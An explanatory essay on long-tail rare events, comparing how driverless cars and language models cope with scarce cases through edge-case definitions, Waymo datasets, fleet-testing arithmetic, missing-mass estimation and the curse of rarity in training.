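# Long-tail rare events in driving, text and code

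## Long tails, driverless cars and language models

In machine learning, a long tail is a large set of case types that are each rare but together make up too large a share of all cases to ignore. The term often comes up in discussions of driverless cars because public roads keep producing situations that no engineer anticipated. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, also have long tails, which include languages with few speakers, obscure facts and unusual programming errors. From about 2017, a number of sceptics argued that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, could not handle rare road events. Some of them expected language systems to stall for the same reason.

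One often-retold story comes from Google's early test drives in Mountain View, California. According to Johnson (2014), in *For Google's self-driving cars, learning to deal with the bizarre is essential*, the company's cars had driven 700,000 miles and had come across an elderly woman in a motorised wheelchair chasing a duck around the street with a broom, at which point the car stopped. Chris Urmson, then the project's director, told a conference that he "never would have come up with that scenario", however long anyone gave him, according to Government Technology's *Google tests autonomous cars for weird situations on surface streets*. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said in a talk at the Automotive News World Congress in Detroit that nobody had written code for such an event, yet the car waited until the way was clear and then drove on, according to WardsAuto.

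Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Sepedi, a South African language, for the date by which a particular lower court must receive a form. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research, reports that performance drops severely in Sepedi, and that models which do well on bar exam questions frequently make things up about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts.

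Driverless cars and language models both encounter things that are scarce in their training data, but these rare cases can require different abilities. The car in the duck example needed very little information about ducks. It had to detect that people and animals were moving unpredictably in its path, and waiting was a decent response. This required generalisation, which means correct performance on cases that the training data did not contain. A court's filing deadline, however, can't be worked out by good sense. Unless the rule was in the training data or the model can look it up, its answer is a guess. Such cases require coverage, the extent to which the training data contain examples close to the cases met in use. Many rare cases require some of both, and much of the disagreement between sceptics and their critics is about how much of each.

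### Counting rare kinds

Rarity only makes sense once cases are sorted into kinds. A distribution over kinds of case assigns each kind a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. The sorting is partly a matter of choice. The same event can count as "animal in the road", which is fairly common, or as "duck pursued by wheelchair", which is rare.

In a Zipf distribution the frequency of the *i*-th most common kind falls as a power of *i*:

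f(i) = C / i^s

Here C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and s sets how steeply they fall. With s = 1, the second kind is half as common as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as common. English words roughly follow this pattern, and "the" is the most common. The table applies the formula to an imaginary world with a million kinds of case and s = 1.

| Rank of the kind | Expected cases of that kind in a million | Share of all cases that belong to rarer kinds |
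|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69,500 | 93% |
| 10 | 6,950 | 80% |
| 100 | 695 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 69 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 7 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 16% |

Someone who gathers a million cases in this world can expect about seven examples of the kind at rank 10,000. Nearly a third of the cases the system will encounter belong to even rarer kinds. If instead each kind were half as common as the one before it, the kinds beyond the tenth would account for only one case in a thousand, and collecting examples would soon cover almost all cases. The exponent also matters a great deal. With s = 2, the ten most common kinds would make up 94% of cases, compared with 20% in the table.

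In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare kinds or extreme values keep substantial total weight however far out one looks. Unlike the distribution that halves at every step, the one in the table behaves this way until its list of kinds runs out.

Printed English is somewhat more concentrated in its most common words than the distribution in the table, since a hundred words make up about half of it. Badhe and colleagues describe an approximately Zipfian pattern for facts on the web, where a few facts are repeated very often and most appear rarely.

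Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran an automatic search over 6.4 million miles of driving logs for *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of difficult scenes from the driverless-car company Waymo. The search flagged 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. This gives the size of the tail of rare driving events under one set of criteria, but not its shape, because the same 0.03% could consist of a few hundred kinds of event or a million.

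The criteria also vary between research groups. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset that includes some scenes for their difficulty and others for their rarity. To find the rare ones, its makers ranked kinds of scene by frequency in an older collection and selected from those outside the most common 80% of cases. This rule puts night driving in the long tail, because 88% of the scenes took place by day, although night driving is routine for many taxi drivers. A system's score on "long-tail scenarios" therefore means little unless the reader knows how its testers defined the term.

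### Missing from the data

An out-of-distribution input comes from conditions that differ statistically from those of the training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, gives the example of a car that has to drive in rain when its makers collected data only on sunny days. Koopman adds a less obvious case. A system with plenty of data from both dry and wet roads may have none from damp roads, and may arbitrarily treat them as dry or wet.

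Long-tail events can also be missing because they are too rare to appear in the sample, even though they occur in the conditions where the engineers collected their data. Oil or sand making a dry road slippery is one example. The duck is another, since the cars were already driving those streets. A company that lacks data on rain can go and drive in the rain, but nobody knows where to find thousands of unrelated oddities, and more driving of the same sort turns them up slowly.

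The term "edge case" covers both. It means a situation that is under-represented in, or missing from, a system's training data, whether or not people find it unusual. High-visibility vests are common, but Koopman points out that they are an edge case for a car whose training avoided construction zones.

### Rare kinds and extreme losses

People also use the word "tail" for extreme losses, and the two senses are easy to confuse. Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery in reverse, where the rare outcome is a large loss instead of a large prize. If someone bought a million Powerball tickets and recorded what each one paid, the chance that the record included a grand prize would be about 1 in 292. The record would probably leave out the outcome that matters most to the players.

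A lottery has an extreme tail of values but no long tail of kinds, because it has only a handful of prize tiers. Many severe crashes are also ordinary kinds of events, such as a driver running a red light or a car leaving the road at speed. Vocabulary, by contrast, has an enormous supply of rare words, but getting one wrong usually does little harm. Likewise, the duck was very rare, but it only made the car wait.

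The expected harm from a kind of case depends on how often it comes up, how often the system gets it wrong, and how serious the mistakes are. The Zipf table covers only the first of these. A driverless car could respond sensibly to every strange animal in California and still be dangerous at ordinary junctions, and a chatbot could fail on thousands of obscure topics without doing much harm.

### How the two kinds of system learn

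*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes in some detail how Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, trains its driving model. For years its engineers relied heavily on recordings of human driving, but by 2025 its cars had driven far more miles on their own than those recordings covered. The model now learns in two loops. In one, it drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for the results, a method called reinforcement learning. In the other, a second model, the Critic, flags poor driving in the fleet's logs. Waymo generates a better manoeuvre for each flagged event, trains the driving model on it, and puts the new version through simulation and a safety review before any car receives it.

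The simulated traffic has to react to the driverless car for this to work. In a plain replay of a log, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the driverless car does, which is why Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replay insufficient. Engineers can also simulate events that the fleet has never faced, and Waymo (2026) has shown simulated encounters with a tornado and an elephant. These demonstrations show that the company can produce such scenes, but they do not measure how much better a car drives after practising on them.

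In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model works through a very large corpus of text that people have written and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty. A fact can affect these adjustments only when it appears in the text, so its average influence on the model is proportional to its frequency. Facts in the long tail therefore have little influence, and Badhe and colleagues note that updates from more common material often overwrite it.

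Pretraining produces a system that continues text. To make it useful, developers train it further on human feedback. People judge answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers also set it tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests. These tasks are the closest equivalent in language to the driving simulator, because the model can make many attempts and learn from the results without a human example of each solution. A computer can't check the court deadline in this way unless somebody supplies the right date.

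### Levels, operating areas and units

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard, divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Levels 4 and 5, the system does all of the driving and brings the car to a safe stop if something goes wrong, so nobody on board has to be ready to take over. A Level 4 system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, hours and types of road its makers designed it for. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere in its region of the world where a typically skilled human reasonably could, though it might still have to pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm.

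The levels describe the division of labour that the manufacturer has designed for, not how safe the vehicle is. A vehicle that never leaves one military base can qualify for Level 4. *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, an early sceptical essay by the roboticist Brooks, adopts a broader definition, under which a Level 4 car copes with "all but a few environments such as severe weather", and then discusses Levels 4 and 5 together. A robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver on board, may meet the standard's definition but fall well short of the one Brooks used. Anyone who judges old predictions against present services has to check which definition was meant.

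Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes an operating area in a mapped part of California that includes all road types, speed limits and hours of the day, as well as rain and fog. It rules out driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. Waymo is expanding city by city. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities with public rides in September. In *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, Lambert (2026) reported that the company announced the additional area in October. Such a boundary excludes whole classes of difficulty, such as icy hills, but rare events can still happen inside it, such as a duck appearing on a dry city street.

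The standard allows remote assistance, in which a human at a distance helps a car with situations it cannot manage inside its area, while the car still does the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

Driving reliability is measured as a rate over distance because a drive does not divide into separate questions. A hazard can appear at any moment, and most miles contain none. Measuring by distance also allows a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on the class of crash, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The figures cover more than 170 million miles, up to December 2025.

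A request to a chatbot has a beginning and an end, and someone can grade the answer, so evaluators report the share of answers that are right. In one medical study that Badhe and colleagues cite, open-source models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in the test, even though the prompts described the relevant signs.

There is no simple way to convert between errors per mile and errors per request. At 30 miles an hour, a camera that records ten frames a second takes 1,200 frames in a mile, and the car has to respond acceptably throughout. One serious mistake per thousand miles would put a robotaxi company out of business, while one wrong answer per thousand requests would be excellent for a chatbot. Requests also vary in size, from a single line about a recipe to a day's worth of programming.

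## What counts as an edge case on public roads

The term "edge case" originally meant an extreme value or a boundary condition, as Koopman notes in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (2026). For example, a program that handles people's ages might fail at exactly 18. The term keeps some of this meaning in road testing. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines it as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, which would cover an unusually low sun or an unusually steep hill. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) uses "corner case" for rare combinations of two or more values.

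*Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) defines an edge case as a situation that comes up only occasionally, but often enough across a large fleet to cause problems, and that needs "specific design attention" before a car can deal with it safely. Once engineers have dealt with the situation, it is no longer an edge case. The paper's example of a corner case is an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Designers should expect each of these conditions, so the scene is an edge case only if the combination causes a new problem. A light haze that a human driver would hardly notice can also be an edge case if it makes the car's perception fail.

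Machine-learning researchers tend to define edge cases in terms of data. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) compares the scenes in the training data with all possible driving scenes. It calls a corner case semantic when a new object appears in an otherwise familiar image, and covariate when the whole image changes, as it might in thick fog, but everything in it belongs to a familiar category.

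By 2026 Koopman no longer required an edge case to be rare and looked only at gaps in the training data. Koopman's examples include heavy parkas in summer and ice cream trucks in winter. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included neither rain nor construction zones.

### A stop sign on a pole

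Any good training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but Koopman uses them to show how familiar things can make an unfamiliar scene. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to let go and cross if they intend to, and then drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole of a portable sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The two scenes may look almost the same, but a car that treated the worker's sign as an ordinary stop sign would pause and then drive into the roadworks.

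Other clues could help, though Koopman points out that none is fully reliable. The worker ought to be wearing a high-visibility vest. The construction site may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed map could show where the permanent stop signs are, but maps contain errors, and some vehicles lack maps of some places. School buses raise the same difficulty, because traffic must stay stopped when the bus's stop sign is extended on its arm but can ignore the sign when it is folded back against the bus.

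Common features can form rare combinations. If a road scene can have 100 features, each present in one scene in a hundred independently of the others, then any particular set of three appears together in about one scene in a million. But there are 161,700 sets of three, and about 8% of scenes contain at least three of the features. A car would therefore encounter such combinations often, but any given one very rarely. Real features are not independent. Poles, stop signs and workers appear together at roadworks, so their combination is more common than this multiplication suggests, unless the company has kept its cars away from roadworks while collecting data.

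Most combinations need no special training. A driver who slows down on ice and in glare will probably slow down when both occur, without practising the pair. The worker's stop sign is harder because the way the worker holds it changes what drivers must do. There are therefore fewer difficult combinations than possible ones, and how many fewer depends on how well a system generalises from the parts.

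### From disco balls to police gestures

Some edge cases involve unusual road users. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the driverless-car company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. He thought general-purpose vision software did "a pretty good job" with such sights, and that human behaviour was the harder problem. Koopman lists a standing pedestrian who is travelling at 20 miles an hour, presumably on a scooter.

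Recognising every visible object is sometimes not enough to drive safely. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that Koopman could not see. A car that correctly labelled the person and the dog but drove between them would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, and possibly its owner.

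Bad weather affects both the road surface and the way people use it. Koopman argues that a car trained only on dry and wet roads may have no basis for responding to a frozen or flooded one. Snow also pushes pedestrians off blocked pavements and into the street. Brooks asked in *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* (IEEE Spectrum, August 2017) whether a driverless car should then pass them, as most human drivers would, or crawl behind them and hold up everyone else. Weather also affects many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a blizzard or a flood can trigger the same defect across a fleet before engineers have time to fix it, and that Halloween costumes could do so too.

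Most of the cases in Brooks's 2017 essay on edge cases come from Cambridgeport, the neighbourhood of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Brooks lived. Parked cars line both sides of its narrow one-way streets, so a stopped vehicle blocks the street. One morning Brooks drove to the end of the block to turn right, but construction had closed the street on that side. A small orange sign, about a foot off the ground, read "No Entry". Turning left or going back meant driving the wrong way on a one-way street, so the only fully legal choice was to stay there. Brooks broke the law and drove on, and wondered whether an empty car should do the same or whether empty cars would accumulate at the junction.

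*Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* offers a partial answer. Brad Templeton, who was working at the robotics company Starship, suggested that construction crews log their projects with a phone app before they start. A car with a good map can also notice that the road has changed and ask a human for help. Both measures would alert the car to the closure sooner, but somebody would still have to decide when it may go the wrong way down a one-way street.

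Many of the Cambridgeport cases involve no unusual object at all. Brooks goes through the reasons why a vehicle might be blocking the street and whether a driver behind it should honk:

- A gentle toot will usually move a driver who is texting.
- It may also persuade a ride-hailing driver to pull over further up, while a loud one may cause the driver to stay put out of spite.
- Honking at someone who is helping a frail person out of a car is rude and distressing.
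- Honking at a delivery truck is useless, but it probably won't stop again soon, so it makes sense to wait behind it.
- A garbage truck will stop every few yards, so it is better to turn off at the first side street.
- A plumber's van deserves a blast of the horn.

A car could recognise all of these vehicles perfectly and still respond wrongly, because the right action depends on why each vehicle has stopped. A car that never honked would avoid the worst mistakes but would spend a lot of time waiting.

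Police officers pose a similar problem. A car should obey an officer who waves it through a red light or up onto the pavement, but not a delivery driver who makes the same gesture to get it out of the way. Brooks was "pretty sure" that no deep learning network of the time could follow the long series of gestures an officer uses to clear a jam. Templeton was more hopeful, because computers were already getting better at reading sign languages, which are much more complex.

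Brooks also predicted in the IEEE Spectrum article that bored bystanders would tease the cars by standing at the roadside and pretending to jump off the kerb, which they don't do to human drivers for fear of the consequences. A year later the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that pedestrians routinely stepped in front of Waymo's cars, moved away and stepped back again to hold them up. Recordings of human driving would contain few examples of this, however many miles they covered, because the absence of a driver prompts people to do it.

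Local customs add more variety. Pedestrians in Brooks's neighbourhood look for eye contact before they step out, while in parts of New York people avoid it to make the other side yield. Koopman lists the "Pittsburgh Left", in which a driver turning left goes ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green. According to Templeton, one of Google's cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it kept giving way, and the engineers had to program it to assert its turn.

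In the comments under Brooks's essay, Templeton objected that developers already knew about anything an observer could think of in a few months. They simulated a thousand variants of each oddity. When a car still got stuck, a remote operator could help, and companies could keep their cars off the worst streets. Brooks replied that they hardly disagreed. Brooks had said at the start of the essay that driverless cars would come, and was disputing the widespread prediction that they would be established by 2020. Brooks expected even partial adoption to take at least a decade, and added that avoiding difficult streets would mean no driverless cars in Cambridgeport, perhaps for thirty years. The list of awkward cases was therefore an argument about how long the work would take. But Brooks also doubted that the deep learning of 2017 was good enough for the task, and suspected that the cars might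 eventually need to be as intelligent as people.

### Asking pedestrians to be predictable

Another way to deal with surprises is to make them less common. In 2018 a reporter from The Verge asked Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, whether driverless cars could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick if they had never encountered one before. Ng thought many companies' cars could handle one in a pedestrian crossing, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. He said developers should work with the government to ask people "to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to solve the pogo stick problem.

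In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, Brooks said he hoped Ng had not made the remarks and attributed them to a "Professor Confused". The promise had been that driverless cars would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths. Brooks argued that if governments could change everyone's behaviour by asking, they could already save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year, but people drive drunk even though it is illegal.

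Ng defended the idea to the Los Angeles Times by saying that people had learned not to stand on the tracks in front of a train. The psychologist Gary Marcus answered that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts", and that the world already had trains if cars were safe only when kept apart from people. Ng's idea does have a precedent. The historian Peter Norton told the newspaper that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because car makers lobbied for it in the 1920s. Uber and Waymo said they aimed to handle the world as it was.

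Brooks was right that a government request would not be enough, because it will not make drunks, small children and animals predictable, and a car has to cope with them anyway. More orderly pedestrians might make some encounters rarer, but they would not help a car at a flooded road or a hidden "No Entry" sign. Ng had made more practical suggestions in an earlier essay for Wired, including logging roadworks in advance and giving police a more reliable way to signal to cars. Templeton liked the idea of logging roadworks but was wary of relying on changes to roads and habits, because cities change very slowly and a car that depends on such changes can drive only where they have happened.

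### How often difficult scenes occur

For the Waymo dataset WOD-E2E, an automatic search for such scenes by Xu and colleagues kept 0.1% of the miles driven, and human review cut that to about 0.03%. At this rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. Each clip in the dataset lasts 20 seconds, and a car going 30 miles an hour travels a sixth of a mile in that time. Three miles would therefore amount to about 18 scenes a year, so most drivers would have seen many such scenes.

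The researchers sorted the logs into 11 categories, such as construction, pedestrians, cyclists and debris, and wrote selection criteria for most of them. Some criteria describe unusual events, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or a fire at the roadside. Others cover more common situations, such as a group of cyclists, a merge onto a freeway or an open car door in a narrow street, so the figure is higher than it would have been under stricter criteria.

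The search also depended on how Waymo's software had labelled the objects around the car and their movements in the logs, so it could miss a mislabelled event. Koopman's light haze, which is unremarkable to a human but blinds the car, fits none of the criteria. In one category, the researchers used Gemini, Google's AI model, to look for particular unusual objects.

The WOD-E2E paper used Gemini again to compare its dataset with others, asking it to score the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100. The most unusual tenth of the WOD-E2E scenes averaged about 93, and the dataset as a whole scored well above the others. This supports the claim that the scenes look unusual, but the scores also reflect complexity and risk, and they don't measure how often anything happens on the road.

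*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* uses a different standard for its German dataset, KITScenes LongTail. It judges rarity by comparison with nuScenes, an older dataset from Boston and Singapore. Straight driving and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, and the top speed is around 60 kilometres an hour, so overtaking at more than 100 counted as long-tail driving, even though it is routine on a German motorway. KITScenes LongTail contains a thousand nine-second scenes recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The routes were planned to include many construction zones and intersections, and scenes with bad weather, accidents and road closures were selected. The dataset also includes some ordinary driving at intersections, to test whether models follow instructions.

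They searched for difficult scenes, so their collection can't show how often such scenes occur. But their rule shows how much the definition matters. It counts night driving as long-tail, and if about 12% of Waymo's miles were at night, the same share as in nuScenes, including them would have raised the 0.03% about four hundredfold.

Both datasets collect scenes that are unusual or difficult by some general standard, but neither team checked its scenes against the training data of a particular car. A given car may have trained on thousands of similar scenes, so the number that are edge cases in Koopman's 2026 sense depends on the car.

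### Whether every error is an edge case

Robotaxis have repeatedly had trouble with school buses on American roads. Tech Brew does not count these mishaps as edge cases, because the situation is relatively common. Koopman disagrees, arguing that unless its equipment is defective, a driverless car that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case", meaning something on which it had too little training.

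Taken literally, this makes the explanation circular. The car is said to have passed the bus because the bus was an edge case, and the evidence that it was an edge case is that the car passed it. No error could count against the theory. Koopman's main definition avoids this problem because it refers to the contents of the training data, which someone could in principle examine before the car goes out. Under that definition, a car can also handle an edge case well. The circularity comes only from the added claim that every mistake must have the same cause.

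Mistakes can have causes other than a shortage of examples. Two people standing at a corner may be about to cross or may just be chatting, and a car trained on millions of examples of people at corners could still guess wrong. The training examples might be mislabeled, or the training might reward progress too much and caution too little. A remote assistant might give the car bad advice, as happened with a school bus in Austin in January 2026. Koopman acknowledges that adding training data does not always fix a fault, and cites a school district's failed attempt to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for buses. If a car has seen many buses and still makes mistakes around them, a shortage of examples is a poor explanation. Koopman's slides use a looser phrase, "insufficiently addressed in training", which would cover this case but also almost any other failure of a trained system.

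Koopman defines edge cases this broadly because companies sometimes call an embarrassing incident a rare edge case to suggest that it hardly matters. Koopman wants them to treat every failure as a safety problem they have to fix. The definition makes sense as a rule about responsibility, but to explain why cars fail, it needs a measure of coverage that does not depend on the failures. A researcher could count how many training scenes resemble each test scene, then check whether errors cluster where the count is low. If they did, a lack of coverage would help explain the errors, but if errors were just as frequent in well-covered scenes, the cause would have to be something else.

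The 2019 definition from Koopman, Kane and Black can also mislead because it covers only situations that a car would not have handled without special effort from its designers. It therefore excludes the woman chasing the duck, for whom Google's car waited. Using this definition to judge how well cars handle the unexpected would leave out the unusual situations they handled without that effort.

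## The arithmetic of rare events

A fleet's failure rate does not show how much safer further testing would make it. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary fleets that each encounter one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Each fleet's company tests its cars for a billion miles and fixes every fault it finds.

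By the end, each fleet has had about 1,000 surprises. The first has encountered every kind about ten times, so its engineers have had several chances to fix each one and may have fixed them all. The second has encountered only about 1,000 of its 100,000 kinds. Even if every fix works, 99% of the kinds remain, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

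More driving helps the second company very slowly. If a kind of surprise comes up once every L miles on average, the chance that it has not come up after D miles is

e^(−D/L)

To get rid of 99% of its surprises, the first company has to drive about 460 million miles and the second about 460 billion.

Real surprises would vary in frequency, with some kinds coming up every week and others once in a lifetime, so a company would probably make quick progress at first and then slow down. The example also assumes that every fix works, and Koopman has since pointed out that some don't. Koopman did not claim to know which fleet resembles the real world. The next slide in the talk described real surprises as having a heavy-tailed distribution, with a question mark after the phrase.

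### Estimating what has not turned up yet

The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of case not yet seen in a sample. If the sample is a fleet's 1,000 surprises, the missing mass is the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind. In Koopman's example, this is about 0.005% for the first fleet and 99% for the second. A real company couldn't calculate it this way, because it wouldn't know how many kinds there are.

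The missing mass is the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before, and it can be estimated from how often past observations repeat. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives this definition and notes that the estimate is, on average, very close to the missing mass.

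To understand why, take one surprise out of the sample and check whether its kind appears among the rest. If it doesn't, that surprise would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. Do the same for each surprise in turn, and the share that would have been new is exactly the share whose kind appears once. In symbols, if kind *i* has probability p_i, the expected missing mass after n observations is

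Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

and the expected Good–Turing estimate is the same sum with n − 1 in place of n.

In the second fleet, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would each be the only one of its kind and the other ten would form five matching pairs, so the estimate is 99%. In the first fleet, there is only about a 5% chance that even one kind has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is nearly always zero. A Zipf distribution can fall in between. With a million kinds and an exponent of 1, as in the table near the start, the missing mass is about 15% after a million cases and just under 3% after ten million.

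A thousand surprises are more than enough to tell Koopman's two fleets apart. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that, for the least favourable distribution, the mean squared error of the missing-mass estimate lies between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With n = 1,000, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points.

The estimate is less useful once the missing mass is small. A safety engineer may need to know whether new kinds make up one surprise in a thousand or one in a million, and an estimate of zero can't distinguish the two. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator can achieve a small relative error for every distribution, so the engineer has to assume something about the tail. The estimate also holds only for the conditions in which the surprises occurred, so a company that moves from Phoenix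 to Boston can't assume its old figure still applies.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the share of prompts that appear just once in the training data to set a lower limit on how often a language model will make up arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. Einstein's birthday appears so often in the data that models rarely get it wrong. But a model can't work out an obscure person's birthday by generalising, just as it can't work out a court's filing deadline.

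### Miles needed to demonstrate a fatality rate

A company may want to prove that its cars are safe without sorting their failures into kinds. In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far it would have to drive. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started with a fleet that has no fatal crashes at all during the test. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death, the chance of getting through n miles is R^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than R implies, the company needs R^n to be no more than 5%, which gives

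n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, the formula gives 275 million miles, or about three times the average distance between deaths. Koopman's talk used a similar rule of thumb, which is to test for three to ten times the distance between critical mishaps. At one mishap per 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world.

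A fleet with a perfect record needs the fewest miles to demonstrate its safety. To measure a fleet's fatality rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive to have an 80% chance of proving it. The table shows the distances, in miles, at 95% confidence.

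| What the test has to show | Fatalities | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no failures during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These distances apply whatever the shape of the tail, because the method counts all failures regardless of type. Koopman's two fleets would get the same result on such a test before any fixes. But the method assumes a constant failure rate, so miles driven before a major software update are weaker evidence of how often the car will fail afterward.

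Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Their assumed fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the same pace, 10,000 cars would need about six weeks for the shorter distance and five years for the longer one. A large commercial fleet can therefore collect the evidence, but it exposes the public to the risk in the meantime. By this reckoning, the 170 million miles behind Waymo's crash figures would be enough to compare injuries and crashes, but not deaths.

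Koopman's second company would need to drive 460 billion miles to remove 99% of its surprises. Americans together drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so they cover that distance in about eight weeks. A company that could record and learn from every car in the country would soon encounter most of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, although someone would still have to find them in the recordings.

People still cite the RAND paper in debates about driverless cars. In December 2025, the security writer Bruce Schneier cited it in *AI vs. Human Drivers* to argue for using measures other than side-by-side comparisons with human drivers.

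### Why the learning signal weakens

As a car becomes safer, it has fewer dangerous encounters, so its developers have less data for improving it further. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity and trace it to how neural networks learn.

At each training step, a program calculates how the network's weights should change to improve the result on each example in a batch. These changes are the example's gradient. The program averages the gradients and adjusts the weights accordingly. Suppose that one example in a million is a near miss or a crash, and that the gradients from ordinary driving cancel out on average. Most batches then contain no dangerous events, so their average gradient is just noise from ordinary driving.

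Liu and Feng compare this average with one in which every ordinary example counts as zero. Both have the same expected value, but under the paper's assumptions the variance of the first is at least 1/ρ times that of the second, where ρ is the share of examples that are dangerous. If one example in a million is dangerous, the first variance is at least a million times the second. The paper calls this growth exponential, but only because it measures rarity by the logarithm of ρ. When dangerous examples become ten times rarer, the minimum ratio becomes ten times larger.

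Suppose a fraction ρ of the examples are dangerous and each contributes a gradient of size g, while the ordinary ones contribute noise of size σ. In the average over a batch of n examples, the useful part is ρg and the noise is about σ/√n. The useful part exceeds the noise only when n is above about σ²/(ρ²g²), so events that are ten times rarer require about a hundred times as much data. If the program could discard the ordinary examples, the rarer events would require only ten times as much.

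It is difficult to identify the right examples to keep. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) point out that training on crashes alone would not be enough, because near misses are also needed to show what a successful escape looks like. Methods for rebalancing uneven data usually handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, whereas in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Liu and Feng suggest collecting or simulating more rare events, building models that generalise better, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors.

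The theorem assumes that the network learns nothing about the task from ordinary driving. This is reasonable for Liu and Feng's earlier task of training simulated traffic to provoke crashes. It is less reasonable for a car learning to recognise pedestrians, because seeing a million people walk safely along a pavement can help it detect the one who steps into the road. The theorem also assumes that the size of a gradient is unrelated to whether the event is dangerous. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible at the start of training, when the weights are random.

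Liu and Feng say that the distribution need not have a long tail for the curse to apply. It would apply even if all crashes were of one kind, provided they were rare. Koopman's second fleet has a different problem, because its surprises are of so many kinds that fixing the ones it has encountered barely reduces the total.

### How the tail's exponent sets the speed of learning

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) studies how quickly errors fall when some kinds of case are much more common than others. It considers a learner that can only memorise. The learner stores the right answer for each kind of case it sees, so it answers correctly when that kind comes up again and fails on any new kind. Its expected error is therefore the expected missing mass. With m equally common kinds, the error after n cases is about e^(−n/m). Koopman's two fleets are examples with m = 100 and m = 100,000.

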